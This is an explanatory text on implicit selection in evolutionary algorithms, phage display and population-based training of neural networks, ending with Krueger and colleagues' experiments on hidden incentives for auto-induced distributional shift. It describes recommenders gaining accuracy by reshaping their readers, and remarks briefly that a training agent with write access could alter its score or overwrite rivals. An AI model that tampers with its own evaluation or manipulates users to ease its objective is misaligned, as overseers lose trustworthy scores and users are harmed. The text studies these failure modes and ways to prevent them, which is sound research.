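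Better evidence for protection comes from experiments in which the designer supplies the inactive code, or introns. Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1995), in *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, found that supplied introns partly took over the role of evolved ones. This would be expected if evolved introns serve as protection, but the argument from numbers gives no reason to expect it. Because the replacement was only partial, both causes may contribute.

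A sharper test would give each instruction a fixed 1 per cent chance of an error, however long the program is. A program with 40 active instructions would then keep all of them intact 67 per cent of the time, whether it carried 10 inactive instructions or 160. Because padding would offer no protection, growth under these conditions would favour Langdon and Poli's explanation. Recording parentage would also help distinguish the two explanations. If padding protects programs, then among parents with equal scores, longer ones should leave more intact offspring. If Langdon and Poli's explanation is right, offspring that keep their parent's score should be longer, on average, than the parent.

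### Survival of the flattest

Copying errors can also determine which self-replicating programs outcompete others. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) started two populations of such programs from each of 40 ancestors. The two environments were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate.

In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genotype in the low-mutation population replicated at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart in the high-mutation population. Wilke and colleagues then had the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower replicator gained the advantage as the mutation rate rose.

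A Caltech press release explains the result with a landscape in which height represents replication rate. The fast genotypes occupy a high, narrow peak, where a small change usually leads to a steep drop, while the slow ones occupy a lower, broader peak, where most changes make little difference. The researchers therefore called the effect "survival of the flattest".

A simple calculation reproduces the switch. Suppose the fast type makes 1.5 copies in the time the slow type makes 1, and a mutation harms the fast type with probability 0.8 and the slow type with probability 0.3. If each copy carries U mutations on average, scattered at random, the chance that it escapes harm is e^(−0.8U) for the fast type and e^(−0.3U) for the slow one. At U = 0.5, the fast type leaves 1.01 working copies and the slow type 0.86. At U = 2, the fast type leaves 0.30 and the slow type 0.55. The two are equal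 at U = ln 1.5 / 0.5, or about 0.81 mutations per copy.

"Working copies" here includes copies with harmless changes, so the competitors are groups of related genotypes. According to quasi-species theory, which Wilke and colleagues set out to test, selection favours the group with the highest average replication rate. The replication rate of a single genotype may therefore not be enough to predict the winner.

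Nobody ranked the programs in these competitions, so the replication rate takes the place of the designer's score. The experiment is strong evidence that robustness can outweigh a 1.5-fold advantage in copying. It applies to a scoring algorithm only by analogy, where the fast type corresponds to a program whose score earns it 1.5 times as many places in the next generation. The analogy is close because effective fitness is also calculated by multiplying a program's places by the chance that a copy is intact.

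### Fast-growing viruses in phage display

Biologists have met the same problem in phage display, a laboratory method that uses phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers insert random DNA into phage genomes so that each phage carries a short protein chain, or peptide, on its surface and the DNA for that peptide inside. They expose as many as a billion different phages to a target, wash away those that do not stick, and let the rest multiply in bacteria. After a few rounds, they sequence the phages that remain. Binding serves as the designer's score because it determines which phages go on to multiply, but the phages and bacteria do the copying.

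In *A target-unrelated peptide in an M13 phage display library*, Brammer and colleagues (2008) screened a widely used commercial library for peptides that bind zinc. They repeatedly recovered the peptide HAIYPRH (each letter stands for an amino acid), but binding tests showed that it did not bind zinc. Other laboratories had recovered the same peptide with unrelated targets. *Phage Display* (Vodnik, Zager and colleagues, 2011) lists a bacterial toxin, mouse muscle and printing paper among them.

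Brammer and colleagues let the library multiply several times without any target, and phages with the peptide HAIYPRH still became more common. They sequenced these phages and found a mutation in the site where the bacterium's protein-making machinery attaches to read gene II, which the phage needs to replicate its DNA. When they tested the peptide and the mutation separately, phages with only the mutation multiplied faster than normal, while phages with only HAIYPRH multiplied at the normal rate. The peptide had therefore spread as a correlated response to implicit selection on the mutation, and any other peptide on the same genome would have spread equally well.

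The library's designers had unintentionally made such mutations advantageous. Zygiel, Noren and colleagues (2017), in *Various mutations compensate for a deleterious lacZα insert in the replication enhancer*, trace the problem to a marker gene that interrupts a stretch of DNA which speeds up replication. After 135 minutes, cultures of phages with the marker contained about a hundredth as many phages as cultures of the natural virus. Mutations near gene II restored the natural speed, and some phages regained it by losing most of the marker. Three of the gene II mutations made no difference when Zygiel and colleagues put them into the natural virus, so their advantage came only from compensating for the defect in the library's phages.

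The bias can ruin a screen. Sell, Bakhshinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Using NGS to Uncover the Corruption of a Peptide Phage Display Selection*, looked for peptides that bind CD4, a protein on human immune cells. After three rounds they picked 57 phages, which carried 30 different peptides. Neither of the two promising candidates they identified bound CD4 specifically. They then sequenced the whole pool and found that a single fast-growing phage made up 95 per cent of it. They had missed it because they picked only phages that formed blue spots on a plate of bacteria, and this phage had lost most of the marker gene that produces the blue colour.

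Vodnik and colleagues note that screens of the library do not consistently enrich the fast-growing HAIYPRH clone, and that fast growers are more likely to be enriched when the library contains only weak or moderate binders. This fits the override condition, since explicit selection is weak when no variant binds strongly. A fast grower may also be a real binder. Several groups have reported that HAIYPRH binds particular targets, including the human transferrin receptor.

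### Amplifying the library without a target

To detect fast growers, researchers can repeat the procedure without scoring the variants. They take the naive library, which has not yet been exposed to any target, and let it multiply for as many rounds as the real screen. Variants that become common in this control do so for reasons other than binding. Bakhshinejad and Kjaer (2025), in *On the origin of non-specific binders*, describe comparing the two runs by dividing a peptide's share after the real screen by its share after amplification alone. They call this ratio the enrichment factor.

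For example, suppose peptide X makes up 2 per cent of the phages both after the screen and after amplification alone. Its enrichment factor is 1, so exposure to the target did not increase its share. Peptide Y makes up 0.1 per cent after the screen but only 0.001 per cent after amplification alone, so its enrichment factor is 100. A researcher who ranked the peptides by abundance would choose X, although Y is the better candidate. Bakhshinejad and Kjaer report that few studies have used the amplification-only control.

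More washing or a better binding test cannot replace it. Some false positives are proxy failures: phages that pass the binding test because they stick to the plastic dish instead of the target. Researchers can remove many of these by first exposing the library to an empty dish. A fast-growing phage may not stick to the dish, so it can survive this step and multiply afterwards.

In *Prospective identification of parasitic sequences in phage display screens* (2013), Matochko, Li and colleagues used the control to measure the bias across a whole library. After one round of amplification without a target, six peptides out of roughly a billion accounted for about 8 per cent of the phages, and 35 accounted for about 20 per cent. By repeating the experiment, they identified 770 fast-growing peptides, 197 of which had already appeared in published work with the same library. Many of these peptides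 had a confirmed function, such as binding a target. The bias therefore also affects successful screens, which tend to find fast-growing binders and miss slow-growing ones.

Matochko and colleagues also found a way to remove the fast growers' advantage. They divided a million phages and their bacteria among more than a million droplets, so that each phage could multiply separately, and the fast growers no longer took over. Zygiel and colleagues' measurements suggest why this works. In separate cultures, the library's phages and the natural virus reached about the same concentration after five hours, so growing slowly matters little when a phage doesn't have to share its bacteria with a faster one. The drawback is that a million phages are only a thousandth of the full library.

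In an evolutionary algorithm, the same control is to give every program equal odds of being a parent. This exposes programs that make extra copies of themselves but misses programs that gain by protecting their code, because without scoring, damaged copies reproduce as often as intact ones. Turning off mutation and crossover doesn't identify protection either, because it removes the advantage of being protected, and the program declines just as it would if mutation bias had caused its spread. To tell these two causes apart, the designer needs to return to the record of parents and count only intact offspring.

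## Population-based training and its weight-copying step

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. How well it learns also depends on hyperparameters, settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. Researchers often find good hyperparameters by running the whole training process many times. *Population-based training* (PBT) looks for them during a single run. It trains many networks at once and periodically overwrites weak ones with copies of strong ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

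### The algorithm

Each network trains on its own worker, a process with its own share of the processors. A worker repeats five operations:

1. Step: the worker updates the network's weights by gradient descent, the standard training method, using its current settings.
2. Eval: it measures the network's performance. In the game experiments, it used the rewards from the last ten episodes, an episode being one play of the game.
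3. Ready: it checks whether it has trained for long enough since the last comparison. In the game experiments, this took between 1 million and 10 million game steps.
4. Exploit: it compares its score with those of other workers and, if its own is low, takes over the weights and settings of a better one.
5. Explore: it changes the copied settings slightly and then goes back to training.

Under the truncation rule for the exploit step, a worker in the bottom 20 per cent copies a random member of the top 20 per cent, and all the others continue unchanged. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried two rules that compare a worker with another chosen at random. In a binary tournament, the worker copies the other if the other's score is higher. Under the t-test rule, it copies the other only if the other's average over ten episodes is higher by a statistically significant margin.

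The explore step usually multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. It can instead draw a new value from the original range.

PBT can select models by an eval score that differs from the quantity gradient descent improves. For example, it can select translation models by their BLEU score, which researchers use to judge translation systems. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and gradient descent usually cannot optimise it directly.

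Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search, in which the same number of workers train independently with random settings. PBT raised the best network's average from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance on a set of 3D tasks, from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on small StarCraft II tasks.

### What weight copying contributes

A toy problem in the same paper shows why copying weights can help. Two numbers start at 0.9, and the score is highest, at 1.2, when both are zero. One worker's settings let it reduce only the first number, and the other's only the second. On their own, both get stuck at about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the better one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its own update direction, they reach the optimum, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

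Jaderberg and colleagues then tested the two kinds of copying separately in populations of 20 game-playing networks. In one version, workers copied and perturbed settings but kept their own weights. In the other, they copied only weights.

| Level | No copying | Settings only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
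| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

They conclude that copying weights brings some improvement by itself and that the combination works best. The scores support the second conclusion better than the first. Full PBT has the highest average, 68.4, but copying weights alone averages 55.3, slightly less than the 57.5 for no copying. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores.

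A recent experiment with language models gives clearer evidence. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained populations of eight networks on logic puzzles. One version copied weights but kept the same settings for all eight networks, so they differed only through chance events in training. With carefully tuned starting settings, independent networks averaged 75.4 per cent on the test puzzles, against 77.7 per cent with weight copying alone and 77.6 per cent with full PBT. With poor starting settings, the figures were 40.9, 70.1 and 76.4 per cent. Weight copying accounted for all of the gain with tuned settings and 29 of the 36 points with poor settings. The independent networks with poor settings improved at first and then deteriorated.

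Part of this benefit comes from luck. Jaderberg and colleagues note that when a network gets lucky while exploring its environment, PBT quickly spreads it to more workers, so the whole population benefits. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues tested this in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) with 32 networks that all kept the same default settings. Weight copying did better than independent training on two simulated robots, but it could also do worse. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute a "non-negligible share" of the gains from population methods to luck in exploration.

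This kind of luck differs from luck in the evaluation. A network that finds a shortcut through a maze by chance stores it in its weights, so its copies inherit the shortcut and the higher score. Copying that network is ordinary explicit selection, even though the discovery was accidental.

### PBT in 2025 and 2026

PBT is still used mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. The settings that work well change as the network improves, and PBT can adjust them during training. Doulazmi and colleagues call PBT popular among practitioners and cite a 2025 project that trained agents by self-play.

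Much recent research concerns how to run population-based training. Several variants replace the random perturbation with Bayesian optimisation, which predicts good settings from earlier results. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) report that no variant consistently outperforms the others and that results depend heavily on the number of training steps between copying rounds. Their version restarts whenever progress stalls, each time with a longer interval between rounds. Across eight image-classification and robot-control tasks, it matched or beat five earlier variants on average, with a budget of only eight full training runs.

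According to Xu and colleagues, PBT has seen little use in the post-training of language models, the stage that follows general training on text. They tested it on four benchmarks, covering logic puzzles, mathematics, programming and personal-assistant tasks. PBT outperformed independent training on all four, with the same number of networks and amount of computing.

### Forty workers

In the following example, 40 workers use the truncation rule and all become ready at the same time, so copying happens in rounds. In each round, each of the 8 lowest scorers copies one of the 8 highest, chosen at random. A copy belongs to its parent's lineage even though the explore step has changed its settings.

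A worker in the top 8 keeps its network, and each of the 8 copiers picks that network with probability 1/8. The network therefore has an average of 1 + 8 × 1/8 = 2 copies at the next count. A network in the middle 24 has exactly one copy, and a network in the bottom 8 has none.

Suppose one network and all its descendants always score higher than the rest. On average, the lineage doubles each round from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 workers. It then occupies every place in the top 8, so all the copiers join it and it grows to 16, 24, 32 and 40. At this average pace, the takeover would take seven rounds. Chance delays raise the average to about 7.7 rounds, since there is, for example, a 34 per cent chance, (7/8)^8, that no worker copies the first network in the first round.

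If the scores are pure noise, drawn afresh in every round, the rule copies random networks over other random networks, but lineages still disappear. If B workers copy a given top network, there are B + 1 identical networks, which form B(B + 1)/2 pairs. This averages 1.44, so the 8 top networks produce an average of 11.5 pairs, out of 780 in the population. Two random workers therefore have the same parent with a probability of about 1 in 68, and tracing them back to a common ancestor takes about 68 rounds on average. For all 40 workers, a standard approximation from population genetics gives about 130 rounds.

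One surviving lineage therefore doesn't prove that selection occurred. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, and in both, all the final networks descended from a single initial one. They point out that the number of original lineages can only fall. One tree covered a population of 45 image generators trained for a million steps, with scores compared every 5,000 steps, or about 200 rounds. With pure noise, the same approximation gives a common ancestor after about 150 rounds, so chance alone would usually have left one lineage too.

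The speed of a takeover is more informative, since noise would almost never fill 40 places in seven or eight rounds. A designer can also re-evaluate the copies on fresh episodes. If the parent's high score was luck, its copies will score no better than average.

### Why a network in PBT cannot copy itself

A network in PBT produces moves in a game, a translation or an image. Separate code evaluates that output, compares the scores and copies the weights. Each worker runs the comparison without a central coordinator, but every worker uses the same code, and training never changes it. A network can therefore affect how often its weights are copied only by affecting scores.

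A network cannot get extra copies through its own behavior, because each exploit step makes one copy whatever the network does. Compute share gives no separate advantage either. In a blog post about the method, *Population based training of neural networks*, Jaderberg (2017) explains that PBT can dedicate more training time to promising models. It does so by giving their copies more workers, so the extra time also depends on the score. If all workers become ready together, persistence depends on the score as well. Two networks with equal scores then have the same expected number of copies in that round, and β_r, the strength of selection on an unscored trait, is zero.

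The argument holds only if networks cannot access the copying code or its records. The worker processes in Xu and colleagues' system exchange scores and weights through a shared file system. If an agent in training had permission to write to those files, it could change its score or overwrite another network directly.

### Routes for traits the designer did not mean to reward

Even when networks have no access to the copying code, there are five ways that traits the designer did not mean to reward could spread or that lucky networks could displace better ones. Most of these depend on errors in the score.

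| Route | Cause | Evidence from PBT |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy evaluation | Error in the score, leading to drift | Noise observed |
| Workers ready at different rates | Error in the score favours fast workers; implicit selection favours slow ones | Differences in speed observed, but not the resulting selection |
| Robustness to perturbed settings | Implicit selection | Damage from perturbation observed, but not the spread of robust networks |
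| Scores that depend on other members | Error in the score, if the designer wants absolute skill | Observed |
| Short-term gain over long-term promise | Error in the score | Observed |

When evaluation is noisy, a network can be copied because of a lucky score that its copies don't inherit. Noise therefore weakens explicit selection, as it did for the sorting programs, and adds drift. This is not implicit selection, because copying still depends on the score.

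Xu and colleagues scored each language model on 229 puzzles, with two attempts at each. At 77 per cent accuracy, sampling alone can give such a score a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so they made copying harder. A worker copies another's weights only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best score by more than 5 per cent of that score or one standard deviation of the population's scores, whichever is larger. With a best score of 78, the gap must exceed 3.9 points or one standard deviation, whichever is larger. A worker with a smaller gap may change its settings but keeps its weights.

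Networks with erratic scores gain nothing from the basic truncation rule if the noise is symmetric, because they land in the bottom 20 per cent as often as in the top. They could gain in a system like Xu and colleagues', where workers can also copy networks saved earlier in the run whose recorded scores match or beat the current best. Workers can then keep copying a network after a single lucky evaluation, until another network beats its score.

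The original algorithm does not wait for slow workers, so workers reach the copying step at different rates. A worker's speed depends partly on settings that copies inherit. Xu and colleagues note that training is faster with smaller batches (the groups of examples used for each update), and that sampling a language model's answers more randomly can make them longer and so slower to produce.

Fast workers have done more training by the time the code compares the latest scores. Xu and colleagues object that this favours workers that use more computing over workers that use it efficiently. Because the advantage comes through the score, it is an error in the score for a designer who wants efficiency. Their version compares each worker only with results that other workers reached in the same running time or less.

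Implicit selection works in the opposite direction. A worker considers overwriting its network only when it is ready, so a poor network on a slow worker persists longer. Suppose half of the 40 workers become ready every hour and half every three hours, and that scores are random. In an average hour, 4 fast workers and 1.3 slow ones overwrite their networks. The 5.3 replacements come equally from both kinds, so the slow kind gains 1.3 workers an hour with no advantage in score. This is selection only if the slowness comes from inherited settings, because a network copied from a slow machine does not make the new worker's machine slow.

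Without a time limit, a worker that hangs would keep its network indefinitely. Xu and colleagues' software prevents this by forcing a worker to copy another network or change its settings if no new evaluation arrives for 2.5 hours, or 4 hours on one benchmark. Their comparison with independent training does not isolate the effect of speed.

Asynchronous evolutionary algorithms can implicitly select for speed by favouring candidates that are quick to evaluate, as in Karns and Desell's simulations. *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias* (2021) reports a significant drift towards regions of the search space with shorter evaluation times when the algorithm chose parents from a large pool that included frequently searched solutions. According to *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023), much of the bias disappears if each new candidate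 competes only against its parent. These results don't transfer directly to PBT, because a PBT network keeps its worker however fast it trains, whereas a fast candidate in those algorithms can become a parent sooner and frees its processor for another candidate.

Population-based training implicitly selects for networks that still work when their settings change. The explore step changes the copy's settings but not the original's. Suppose networks A and B have the same high score, but the change ruins half of A's copies and none of B's. While both lineages are small and stay in the top 20 per cent, the number of working networks grows on average by a factor of 1.5 per round in A's lineage and 2 in B's. After two rounds, A's lineage has 2.25 working networks on average and B's has 4. This is the same kind of implicit selection as effective fitness in genetic programming. A designer may welcome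 it, since robust networks are easier to train.

In Jaderberg and colleagues' Atari runs, the explore step sometimes caused a sharp drop in reward, even late in training. In the image-generator runs, almost every network improved on its parent. These observations show that perturbation can harm copies, but not that robust networks spread as a result.

In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) analyse PBT mathematically for the case where training is much faster than copying. Training with any given settings then settles into the same distribution of weights wherever it starts. How fast those settings spread through the population depends on their average score over that distribution, which Borghi and colleagues call effective fitness. They prove that if there is a single best choice of settings and selection is strong enough, the population's average settings move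 towards it.

In this limiting case, training would erase any unscored trait of the copied weights before the next round, so only the settings would pass from one generation to the next. Real runs can be far from that limit. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with identical settings, copying weights raised accuracy from 40.9 to 70.1 per cent, which could not have happened if training had erased the differences between the weights.

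PBT has also trained agents to play against each other, for instance in StarCraft II. If agents are scored by their finishing position in a race, one that blocks its rivals can outrank a faster one. Lap times may then get worse even though the code copies the winner every time. The selection is explicit, but the score measures success against the current population, and copying changes that population. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment with PBT, weight copying changed what the agents learned.

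PBT favors short-term gains over long-term promise because it compares current scores, while the designer usually cares about the final one. Doulazmi and colleagues trained simulated robots and compared scores every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT scored 3,822 on a walking task, against 3,309 for random search. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870, against 7,005 for random search. PBT also finished behind random search on three of the other four tasks.

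### Faster Improvement Rate PBT

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, trace the problem to settings such as the learning rate. Good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training and then lower it. Lowering it at any point usually raises the score at once, so PBT copies networks that lower it early, and their later progress suffers. This is explicit selection on the score at the time of comparison, which is a poor proxy for final performance.

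Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. The first group uses the current score, as in ordinary PBT. Each of the others looks for networks that will do well later, when they train with the settings of the group below it. Extra workers called evaluators test this:

1. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in one group.
2. It trains them with the best settings from the group below.
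3. The code compares its learning curve with those of other evaluators, over stretches where their scores are similar. The original network's fitness is higher if its curve rises faster.
4. If the evaluator is also improving significantly faster than the best network in the group below, that network takes over the evaluator's weights.

A network with a high learning rate may have a mediocre score now but improve quickly once an evaluator lowers the rate. FIRE PBT can therefore keep a network that ordinary PBT would overwrite. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish with the better score.

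Dalibard and Jaderberg tested FIRE PBT on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, with five runs of 50 workers for each method. They then trained a new network from scratch with the best learning-rate schedule from each run. Average test accuracy was 71.7 per cent with PBT's schedules, 76.5 per cent with FIRE PBT's and 76.6 per cent with the hand-tuned schedule. With 22 workers, FIRE PBT still reached 76.0 per cent. It also learned faster and reached higher rewards than PBT and random search on two simulated robots, in three runs per method. FIRE PBT used the same copying rule within each group as ordinary PBT, so the improvement supports classifying the original fault as an error in the score.

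Other researchers have had difficulty checking these results. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it has no public implementation and the paper omits details such as how the method smooths the learning curves. They also consider the method's assumption about improvement rates a strong one.

One alternative lets some networks train for longer before comparing them. It divides 32 workers into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, and allows good networks to move between groups. When a network moves from a faster-copying group to a slower one, only its weights are transferred, so the slower group does not inherit a learning rate that has fallen too early. On a simulated humanoid, this version scored 23,793 after a billion steps, compared with 17,713 for random search and 16,171 for ordinary PBT.

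Changing the interval for the whole population is less reliable. Among the ordinary PBT runs, copying every 50 million steps worked best on the humanoid, but every 25 million worked better on another robot. Less frequent copying also leaves poor networks in place for longer. Early stagnation has causes other than the settings, because PBT sometimes fell behind independent training even when every network kept the same settings. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, as repeated copying replaces different partial solutions with near-identical ones.

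## An experiment in which weight copying changed what agents learned

A network's score in PBT can depend on its surroundings as well as its skill. If its own earlier actions shaped those surroundings, copying the best scorers may favour networks that made their own task easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in a few small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented an earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a 2019 workshop.

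*Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. The main example is a news recommender whose designer measures how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it predicts better, or because it drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be desirable. A good collision alarm makes crashes rarer in the data it later receives, which is what its designer wants.

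### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in game theory, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Krueger and colleagues replaced the second player with the agent's own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
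| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating loses an agent half a point now and gains it a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2.

Each agent consists of a single number, which determines how likely it is to cooperate, and cannot see its previous action. The training rule, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely if it brings more reward. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the agent should learn to defect. They wanted this result because an agent trained only for present reward should not change its surroundings for later benefit. They call the game a "unit test", after the small checks programmers write for single parts of a program. A training method fails the test if its agents cooperate more often than they defect.

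Agents trained without PBT passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which adjusted the learning rate and used the reward on the last step of each interval as the score. The rewards in the game stayed the same, but the agents now often cooperated. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Cooperation was most common in large populations with short intervals between copying rounds, and PBT needed both a large enough population and a short enough interval to produce it.

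The paper's explanation for the effect of population size is that a larger group is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which PBT can then copy. The agents' starting parameters come from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of 10 agents typically starts out cooperating about 82 per cent of the time, the most cooperative of 100 about 92 per cent, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96 per cent. REINFORCE also changes agents slowly when they almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Its average push towards defection is about one-seventh as strong for an agent that cooperates 96 per cent of the time as for one that cooperates 50 per cent of the time.

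Short intervals help because training pushes every agent towards defection between copying rounds, and frequent copying gives PBT more chances to reverse this. In other settings, short intervals can make PBT favour immediate gains. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) reports that a simulated one-legged robot often learned to stand up but not to move. The remedy was to start with an interval of 5 million steps and gradually shorten it to 1 million. A robot may need millions of training steps before a promising way of moving earns more reward, so a short interval can end before the improvement appears. Cooperation in this game is rewarded on the very next step, so its benefit can be measured even within a short interval.

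Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in a prediction task. A network predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss on the current step. But if the network predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step and so easy to predict. Raising the second prediction from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error. Networks that trained alone did not learn to raise the second prediction above 0.5, but populations under PBT often did.

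### Why cooperators score higher

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and has occupied its place in the population for at least one earlier step. Its reward is 1 if it cooperated last time, minus 1/2 if it cooperates now, minus a constant 1/2. On average, this comes to

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

An agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time averages a reward of −0.05, and one that cooperates 10 per cent of the time averages −0.45. The more cooperative agent usually scores higher, so PBT copies it more often. Yet on any step, either agent would earn half a point more by defecting. REINFORCE responds to that half point, whereas PBT compares total rewards, which include the benefit of the agent's previous action.

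PBT can favour cooperation even when it copies after every step and uses only one reward. Krueger and colleagues say this is because it exploits a correlation between an agent's successive actions, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. They suggest that PBT also optimises over a longer period than the training rule does, and they tested each mechanism with a different algorithm.

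To test whether the longer period was responsible for cooperation, they replaced PBT with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports that explanation.

To examine the correlation, they used Q-learning without a population. The agent kept an average of the rewards it had received for each action and chose the action with the higher average 90 per cent of the time. It again gave no weight to future rewards. Even so, 10 of 30 agents cooperated most of the time. Their averages for cooperating came mainly from steps that followed cooperation, while their averages for defecting included many poor rewards from steps that followed defection. Each agent started with an invented memory of a badly rewarded defection, and its first step counted as following cooperation. Without these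 starting conditions, every agent learned to defect.

### Five agents and one defector

Krueger and colleagues illustrate PBT's effect with five agents that do no learning of their own. All five cooperate until agent 1 starts defecting. After every step, PBT overwrites the worst scorer with a copy of the best. Krueger and colleagues work through two steps and say that the cycle then repeats.

It doesn't repeat if each slot keeps its own history when PBT replaces the agent in it. The second step requires this assumption because the new defector in slot 2 receives a reward of 1/2, which it can earn only if the previous occupant's cooperation still counts. In the continuation below, C means cooperate and D means defect, and each row lists slots 1 to 5 in order.

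| Step | Previous actions | Present actions | Rewards | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C C C C C | D C C C C | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Defector 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | D C C C C | D D C C C | −1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0 | Defector 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | D D C C C | D D C C C | −1/2, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | D D C C C | C D C C C | −1, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
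| 5 | C D C C C | C D C C C | 0, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |

After the fifth step, no defectors remain. Slot 2 still has a defection in its history, so the new cooperator there earns −1 on step 6. PBT replaces it with another cooperator, and from step 7 all five agents earn 0. Ties do not affect the outcome, because the tied agents always use the same strategy.

A defector can benefit only once from each slot's earlier cooperation. The cycle can't repeat because slot 1 would have to yield 1/2 again on step 3, and its previous action was a defection. On step 4, the new cooperator in slot 1 scores lower than the remaining defector because of what an earlier agent did in that slot, so the defector lasts one more step.

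The example shows how cooperation survives once it is common, but not how it becomes common. With copying after every step, one cooperator among four defectors earns −1 and PBT overwrites it immediately. The actual experiments avoided this by starting with a mixture of agents. A longer interval between copies would also avoid it. On its second step, a steady cooperator earns 0 while steady defectors earn −1/2, so PBT would copy the cooperator if the agents weren't learning.

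### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. It runs one copy of the environment per agent and moves every agent to a different copy at each step. When an agent cooperates, the benefit therefore goes to the next agent to arrive in that copy. That agent may be a rival, and population-based training (PBT) copies agents according to how they score relative to others.

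The earlier formula shows why this removes the advantage. If agents cooperate half the time on average, and an agent's reward depends on the previous action of another randomly chosen agent, its average reward is 1/2 − p/2 − 1/2, or −p/2.

| Chance that the agent cooperates | Average reward without swapping | Average reward with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 10% | −0.45 | −0.05 |

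With swapping, PBT and the training rule both favour defection. If the five agents in the example move one place round a circle at each step, the single defector's descendants take over all five places after four to seven steps, depending on which cooperator PBT overwrites first.

Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without PBT and kept the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals between copying. With 10 agents and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Drift is one possible cause, because PBT replaces two of the ten agents at every step, so a cooperative lineage can spread by luck before training has changed it much.

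The method works only if the environments do not affect each other. If an agent's influence on an environment lasts for many steps, there must also be more agents than steps in an interval. Otherwise, before PBT compares the scores, agents will return to environments they have already improved. The number of agents matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, because only the latest action counts and a different agent always took it.

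### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader visits, the recommender places an article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The top article makes readers of that type more interested in its topic, and it changes their loyalty to the site according to how interested they already were in that topic. Loyal types visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

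The experiment used 20 recommenders, each with its own simulated readers, and was run 20 times with population-based training (PBT) and 20 times without. PBT compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied only weights between them. Under PBT, accuracy improved faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience.

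The simulation produces some shift whichever algorithm trains the recommender, so the evidence is how much PBT changes that shift. Because PBT also speeds up learning, Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of shift at equal levels of accuracy. PBT caused more shift than independent training only above 60 per cent accuracy, and it caused less at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the opportunity to change their readers.

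This evidence is weaker than that from the prisoner's dilemma. A recommender's accuracy rises when its audience becomes more uniform, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift, and comparing runs at equal accuracy does not fully separate them. PBT copies a network's weights but not its readers. A recommender that scored well only because its readers had become predictable would therefore pass on little of that advantage, whereas one whose recommendations make any audience more predictable would pass on more. A designer could distinguish better prediction from more predictable readers by testing every recommender on a fixed sample of readers it has never influenced. Xu and colleagues take a similar precaution with language models by reporting results on test problems that are not used in copying decisions.

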